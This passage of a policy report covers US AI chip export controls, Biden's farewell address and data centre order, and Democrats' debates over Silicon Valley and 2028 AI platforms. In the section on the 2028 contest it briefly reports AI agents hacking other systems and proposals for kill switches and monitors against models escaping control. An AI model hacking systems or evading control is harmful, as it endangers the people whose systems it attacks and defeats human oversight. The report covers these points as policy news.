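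India and Israel complained that they were not in tier 1, the top group, and Poland was also left out despite being a NATO ally. Defenders could answer that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips and that a government could negotiate a higher cap. This answer was more convincing for small countries than for India, which Carnegie expected to reach its cap quickly. The rule also set out no way for a country to move into tier 1. Carnegie suggested admitting Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union, and giving India a larger allowance.

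Republicans and industry emphasised lost sales. In April 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker urged the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule, saying a new standard would help stop China from taking the lead. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025) called the rule "overly obstructive". The administration answered that validated companies could still install hundreds of thousands of chips abroad. But those companies would have had to accept the paperwork and security costs, and other buyers could not be sure of supplies once their country neared its cap.

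Such buyers might turn to China. Carnegie considered this a real danger if the US shut companies out of foreign markets, although it thought the diffusion rule left most commercial activity alone. Sullivan describes the difference between Chinese and Western computing power as "night and day", which suggests that China is too short of chips at home to export many. That shortage would protect American sales for some years, but not indefinitely if Chinese factories improved.

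### What Trump did instead

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the compliance duties began, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. In the meantime, companies could not be sure whether older requirements that the rule had restated or rewritten still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

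Trump also loosened the controls on China itself. In July 2025 his administration let Nvidia resume sales of a chip it had restricted earlier that year, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 but more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS capped shipments of any such chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the US, and required an independent laboratory to check every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). If American customers bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 200,000, four times the cap Biden had set for India's ordinary buyers.

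Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in foreign data centres, without importing any. In November 2026 the administration restricted this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, and counts linked data centres together. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

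The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies' operations there. BIS said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Carnegie had predicted in May 2025 that smuggling would spread from Southeast Asia to places such as Latin America if the US targeted countries one group at a time. Brazil's inclusion is consistent with that prediction, though it does not prove that chips have been smuggled through Brazil.

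In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the caps, the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It kept the rule's claim of worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and an exemption for chip manufacturing.

### What former Biden officials say

Buchanan mainly regrets that the administration did not do more, sooner. He would have acted earlier on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. The administration restricted its sale to China only about two years after the first chip controls. He would also have used the 2023 technical criteria from the start, restricted chipmaking tools more aggressively and strengthened enforcement. Still, he "wouldn't second-guess much of it". Buchanan helped design the policy and now advises Anthropic and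 other AI companies, so he is not a neutral judge.

Sullivan defends the controls and was somewhat surprised that Trump relaxed them, since Trump's first administration had pioneered the approach by keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines from China. He says the H200 belongs inside the "yard" because it relieves China's biggest shortage. Critics point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an impressive model despite the controls. Sullivan replies that DeepSeek's chief executive would name a lack of computing power as the main obstacle. That is evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers, but Sullivan concedes that the controls' effect on the long-term AI competition is not yet clear.

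Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, was more sceptical. In a December 2024 interview with The Wall Street Journal, she called export controls "speed bumps" for China and said that investment in American innovation mattered more. Her department issued the diffusion rule a few weeks later. Buchanan also says that a lead in chips only "buys us time" and is worth nothing if the US wastes it, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. Raimondo put domestic investment first, while Buchanan wanted tougher controls as well.

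All three were talking mainly about China, so it is hard to tell from their remarks whether they would again cap chip exports to India or Poland.

### What Democrats in Congress say

Congressional Democrats have consistently supported strict controls on chip exports to China. In July 2025, Senate leader Chuck Schumer and four senior colleagues objected when Trump let Nvidia resume sales to China. They called limits on leading-edge chips "the defining barrier" to China's efforts to catch up in AI, according to Axios' *Democrats denounce AI chip sales to China* (2025). Many Republicans agree. The House has passed a Republican bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Tang reports that senators are considering proposals to let Congress review licences for sales to China.

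Democrats' support for the diffusion rule itself has been more qualified. Their first major protest came in May 2025, when Trump announced plans to sell millions of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, days after BIS dropped the rule. Schumer, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and six other Democratic senators pointed out that the rule would have limited sales to both countries. They called the decisions together "a breathtaking rollback" (Export Compliance Daily, *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*, 2025). Wanting to keep powerful chips out of the Gulf does not commit the senators to supporting the rule's limits on Poland or Switzerland.

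Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, gave the most direct verdict in July 2025, when she and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote that the rule "was rightfully criticized for being overly complicated and burdensome" (The Hill, *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*). They asked the Trump administration to keep two parts of the rule in any replacement: incentives for companies to keep most of their computing power for leading models in the US, and "robust" safeguards for data centres abroad. Their reasons were economic as well as military. Warren and Rounds (2025) opened by saying that American workers should build the country's leadership in AI at home.

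A year later Warren defended the worldwide licence requirement more specifically. The Chinese company Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In January 2025 BIS responded with a separate rule that required chipmakers like TSMC to presume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless the chipmaker had carried out certain checks. That rule relied on the licence requirement in the diffusion rule, so it lost much of its force when BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) that the Trump administration had "inadvertently" reopened the route Huawei had used.

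Warren was therefore defending worldwide licensing as a way to stop China from buying chips through intermediaries. That goal seems to have much more support among Democrats than rationing chips to friendly countries, which she and Rounds did not specifically ask to keep in their letter.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, focused on enforcement. In a letter released on 16 November 2026, she accused the Commerce Department of leaving the remote-access loophole open and of resisting other departments' efforts to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) also cites reports that the department suspended an investigation of Megaspeed after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel.

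The remote-access rule became public at almost the same time. BIS (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual admission that lends some support to Cantwell's charge that Commerce had been reluctant to act. The rule addresses her complaint about rented chips and tightens the checks on factories that Warren wanted to strengthen. It does not restore a worldwide licence, so a shell company in a country outside the listed groups may still be able to obtain chips for China.

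## The farewell warning and the dispute over Silicon Valley

On 14 January 2025, the same week that BIS issued the diffusion rule, Biden signed an order offering federal land for AI data centres. The next evening, in his farewell address, he warned that a few very rich people, and the technology companies some of them control, were becoming too powerful. Democrats have argued ever since about whether he drove Silicon Valley towards Trump or was too eager to please it.

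### What Biden said

ABC News' *Five things to know about Biden's farewell address* described the speech mainly as a series of warnings, though Biden also spent some of it summing up his achievements, as presidents often do.

Biden first warned that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America" whose wealth and influence threatened democracy, according to the transcript in *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (Biden, 2025). He compared it to the age of the "robber barons", the industrialists whose monopolies the government broke up in the early twentieth century. He said Americans had made the wealthy of that time play by the same rules as everyone else, without punishing them.

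Biden then said he was concerned about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex". He was alluding to President Dwight Eisenhower's farewell address of January 1961, which warned about the "military-industrial complex", the combination of a large permanent military and a large arms industry. Both benefited from high military spending, and Eisenhower, a former general, feared that together they would gain too much influence over the government. He did not propose to dismantle them, because he thought the country needed both in the Cold War. Eisenhower also warned that a "scientific-technological elite" could capture public policy. That passage is closer to Biden's subject, but Biden did not quote it.

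Biden never defined the tech-industrial complex. He went on to disinformation, the decline of the press and social media companies giving up on fact-checking. Meta had announced a week earlier that it would do so in the US. He then turned to AI, which he called perhaps the most consequential technology of all time. He said it could help end cancer, but that without safeguards it could threaten people's rights, privacy and work, as well as national security. He also said America, not China, must lead its development.

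Most of the remedies Biden proposed in his farewell address were general political reforms, such as higher taxes on billionaires, less secret money in campaigns and term limits for Supreme Court justices. He wanted to hold social media platforms accountable, but he did not ask Congress for an AI law or mention his executive order on AI.

### The data centre order

The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) gives the text of Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed the day before. He told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on their land where companies could build data centres for frontier models. The departments would invite bids by the end of March, close the bidding after 30 days and announce the winners by the end of June. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and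 reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

The companies would own the data centres and lease the land. In return, the departments were to ask them to:

- pay all the costs, including a market rent, environmental reviews and new power lines;
- obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating the models they developed or ran there;
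- plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms on fair terms;
- sell the government access to their models for national security work at market rates or better.

Biden also tried to stop the largest companies from taking every site. The departments had to consult the attorney general about the effect on competition. They also normally had to choose at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified one applied.

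These conditions make the order more consistent with the farewell address than it first appears. Biden offered companies land and faster permits, but they would have had to cover their own costs and accept outside testing. However, very few companies could afford a data centre able to train a frontier model, and the attorney general could only give advice. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) praised a "renewed partnership between the government and industry".

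That partnership was closer to what Eisenhower had described than anything in Biden's speech. The Defense Department would have become the landlord of companies whose models it also wanted to buy. Biden was relying on lease terms to control companies that the government would increasingly depend on, and Eisenhower had worried that such dependence makes control harder.

Trump revoked the order in July 2025, in section 4 of the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, so nobody found out whether the terms would have worked. He kept the idea of building on federal land, and the Energy Department chose four sites that month. Biden had wanted companies to bear all the costs, but Trump told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

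### The case that Biden was too hostile

Dave Vorland, a former Biden official, now works for the Chamber of Progress, a group funded by technology companies. His CalMatters article *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (September 2026) argues that the party should stop treating the people who build technology as political enemies. The commentator Matt Yglesias had given similar advice in April 2025, when Trump's tariffs were hurting the industry. He recommended "more talk about shared prosperity, and less about 'oligarchs'", according to the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog that opposes the idea. Biden had made oligarchy the main theme of his farewell three months earlier.

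Others think Biden was careless with powerful people. Juleanna Glover, a former Republican aide who once advised Elon Musk, spent the summer of 2020 asking Biden's campaign to have him call Musk. The campaign ignored her, she recalled in *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), an article republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. She now wants Democrats to leave large technology companies alone because "we need their support in order to win the White House in 2028".

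The New Democrats also want a closer relationship with the industry. They include Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley. Their plan to work with AI companies in 2027 does not cover how Biden treated those companies in 2023, so reading it as a criticism of him is an inference.

The most serious accusation about AI comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who used to support Democrats and endorsed Trump in July 2024. Andreessen says he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff in May 2024. By his account, the officials said two or three large companies would dominate AI under close government control, and there would be no room for start-ups.

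In The New Republic in April 2026, a former Biden official dismissed the "wild claims" of investors like Andreessen that the administration was their adversary. But the official worked on payments and crypto at another agency, and the article does not discuss these meetings.

Biden's published policies don't match Andreessen's account. The reporting rules in Biden's 2023 order exempted almost every start-up. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting the publication of model weights, which many start-ups rely on. The data centre order later set aside opportunities for smaller companies. Officials may have had private plans they never carried out. They may also have predicted that the cost of training would leave only a few companies at the frontier, and Andreessen may have mistaken the prediction for a policy.

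### The case that he was too friendly

The New Republic writer, probably Alexis Goldstein, was an official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that protects customers of banks and lenders. While running for Congress in Maryland, Goldstein described similar work at the bureau to Leonard (2026), in *Step One, Find the Billionaire Money. Step Two, Take the Billionaire Money*.

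According to the article, Biden's White House "desperately wanted to be liked by Silicon Valley". It invited crypto executives to round tables, and one of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, is now in prison for fraud. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government protected all its deposits, including those far above the usual insurance limit of $250,000 per account. The crypto company Circle had about $3 billion there. David Sacks, one of the investors who had demanded a rescue, later backed Trump and advised him.

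This is good evidence that favours did not win loyalty, but it is mostly about finance. The writer also acknowledges that Biden's Securities and Exchange Commission sued the crypto companies Coinbase and Binance. The only point specific to AI is that Elizabeth Kelly, who worked on AI in Biden's White House, moved to Anthropic. Such moves can give officials a reason to go easy on future employers, but they do not prove that any official did so.

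The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, applies the argument to AI and says the White House was already serving the industry in Biden's last months. The institute's leaders had advised Biden's Federal Trade Commission, so the dispute is partly between two wings of his administration. The data centre order supports the institute's view, as do the voluntary commitments of 2023, whose terms the companies helped to shape.

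Biden's antitrust record, by contrast, supports the claim that he was hostile to Silicon Valley. His officials sued Amazon and Apple, opened a second case against Google, and investigated partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. His chip controls also cost Nvidia sales in China. Overall, he was fairly accommodating to the companies that built AI models, and much tougher on crypto firms and the largest platforms. Both sides can cite this record, but the claim of hostility is weakest on AI.

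### What the industry was angry about

Complaints from individual executives support this reading. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, supported Kamala Harris but in July 2024 called on her to replace Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, over antitrust enforcement. Hoffman was on the board of Microsoft, and Khan had tried to block Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision.

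A different AI policy would have addressed only some of Andreessen's grievances. When he endorsed Trump, he and Horowitz complained about AI policy and crypto enforcement, but he called Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw". The tax would have applied to people worth more than $100 million, and would have counted increases in the value of their investments as income even before they sold them. This was a direct threat to investors in start-ups, whose shares can be hard to sell for years. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, Andreessen also blamed a cultural change, saying that young people had "turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way".

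The change was also much stronger among the very rich than among others in the industry. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, describes it as a hard turn "among technology billionaires". Musk alone spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Harris still won about 68 percent of the vote in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley. That was down from Biden's 73 percent in 2020, but Democrats lost ground in most of the country that year.

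Campaign spending in 2026 suggests that crypto mattered more than AI. *Crypto CEOs Who Spent the Last Few Years Bootlicking Trump* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the crypto industry's spending on the midterms at about $200 million, including more than $55 million to try to stop Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million for crypto and AI super PACs, which can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. The two counts may not cover the same groups, but crypto appears to have supplied most of the money.

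Brown won, and White found that most of the money spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. One crypto lobbyist called the results a "wake-up call". Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some technology leaders are now planning a "dramatic shift in strategy". This weakens Glover's claim that Democrats cannot win without the industry's leaders, though a midterm under an unpopular president is easier to win than a presidential election.

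Democrats in Congress haven't settled their dispute over Silicon Valley. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported in January that 11 advocacy groups had complained to Hakeem Jeffries about the leaders of his AI commission, including Ted Lieu, and their ties to large technology companies. An unnamed House Democratic aide countered that simply condemning data centres could make the party look "myopic". By August, Lieu was saying companies that had given in to Trump should "one thousand percent" face consequences. He was thinking of public hearings and was unsure about prosecutions.

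### The contest for the 2028 nomination

AI became a major subject for likely presidential candidates in September 2026, after AI agents hacked other systems and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for more government oversight. Trump called the warnings a "HOAX". *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) and *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) described how quickly Democrats responded. *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op* (Lyman, 2026), a hostile article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, quotes Harris and Representative Ro Khanna of California.

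| Possible candidate | Position since September 2026 | Nearest policy under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Independent checks on AI companies, and "kill switches" to shut systems down | Companies reported their own tests to the government |
| J.B. Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Promotes a state law under which outsiders check each year that companies follow their safety plans | Voluntary commitments with no outside audit |
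| Jon Ossoff, senator from Georgia | Inspectors in AI companies, a law from Congress and an international treaty | Voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute |
| Ro Khanna, representative from California | A ban on self-improving AI and a new federal agency | No ban, and only existing departments |
| Kamala Harris, former vice president | Slower development, safety standards and a treaty with countries such as China | A 2024 statement with China that humans must control nuclear weapons |

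Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania gave a speech on 17 September about what his state was doing on AI. Like Newsom, he conceded that a state has limited power over a global technology.

All five positions in the table go further than Biden did, but the candidates rarely present them as a continuation of his work. Curi reports remarks by Newsom, Harris and Pritzker, none of which refers to Biden's order. Newsom has his own record to promote, including a state executive order on AI that he signed in September 2023, the month before Biden's. Harris has the most obvious claim to Biden's record, because she announced the AI Safety Institute on a visit to London that November. But in the passages Lyman quotes, she speaks only about the present danger and what Trump should do.

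The candidates' reasons can only be inferred. They may think Biden's order was too weak for the dangers they now describe, or they may see little benefit in reminding voters of an administration that lost. Their silence does not mean they reject what Biden did.

Newsom has made the most detailed proposals. On 18 November he announced a plan to place independent safety monitors inside AI companies and let California officials intervene if a model seemed likely to escape control. He presented the plan as a national template, according to the Politico report in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026). Critics on the left doubt his sincerity. *How Democrats Helped Unleash The AI Tech Bros* (Ali, 2026) cites a report in The Lever that Newsom vetoed a bill requiring kill switches. In 2024 he had rejected SB 1047, which would have required developers of the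 largest models to be able to fully shut them down. Curi adds that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two state laws that his September order speeds up.

Newsom is also friendlier to the industry's leaders than Biden was in his farewell. He would welcome back technology executives who supported Trump, saying "I'm for addition, not subtraction", according to Political Wire's *Newsom Offers Big Tech CEOs a Way Back to Democrats* (2026). He may also give AI leaders a role in shaping regulation. Progressive critics responded with a mocking slogan, *‘Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!’*, which Common Dreams (2026) used as a headline. Combining stricter rules for AI models with a welcome for their owners could reduce the risk of a disaster without doing anything about the concentration of wealth that worried Biden.

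Data centres are another difficulty for anyone who wants to revive Biden's approach. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported that the party was building a national message on public anxiety about AI, and anger at data centres helped Democrats in November. Goldstein wants a federal ban on AI data centres and considers the moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez too weak. Few candidates are therefore likely to campaign on offering federal land for more data centres.

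Sanders has gone furthest on ownership, with a plan for the public to hold stakes in AI companies. Biden's data centre order would have collected rent from the companies and left all the profits with their shareholders. Sanders's plan would give taxpayers a share of the gains if AI made a few companies very valuable. He has supported public stakes in other industries too, and in August 2025 he backed the Trump administration's plan to take one in the chipmaker Intel. But a government that profits when AI companies grow may become more reluctant to restrain them. Eisenhower had the same worry about the arms industry, though the government was only its customer.
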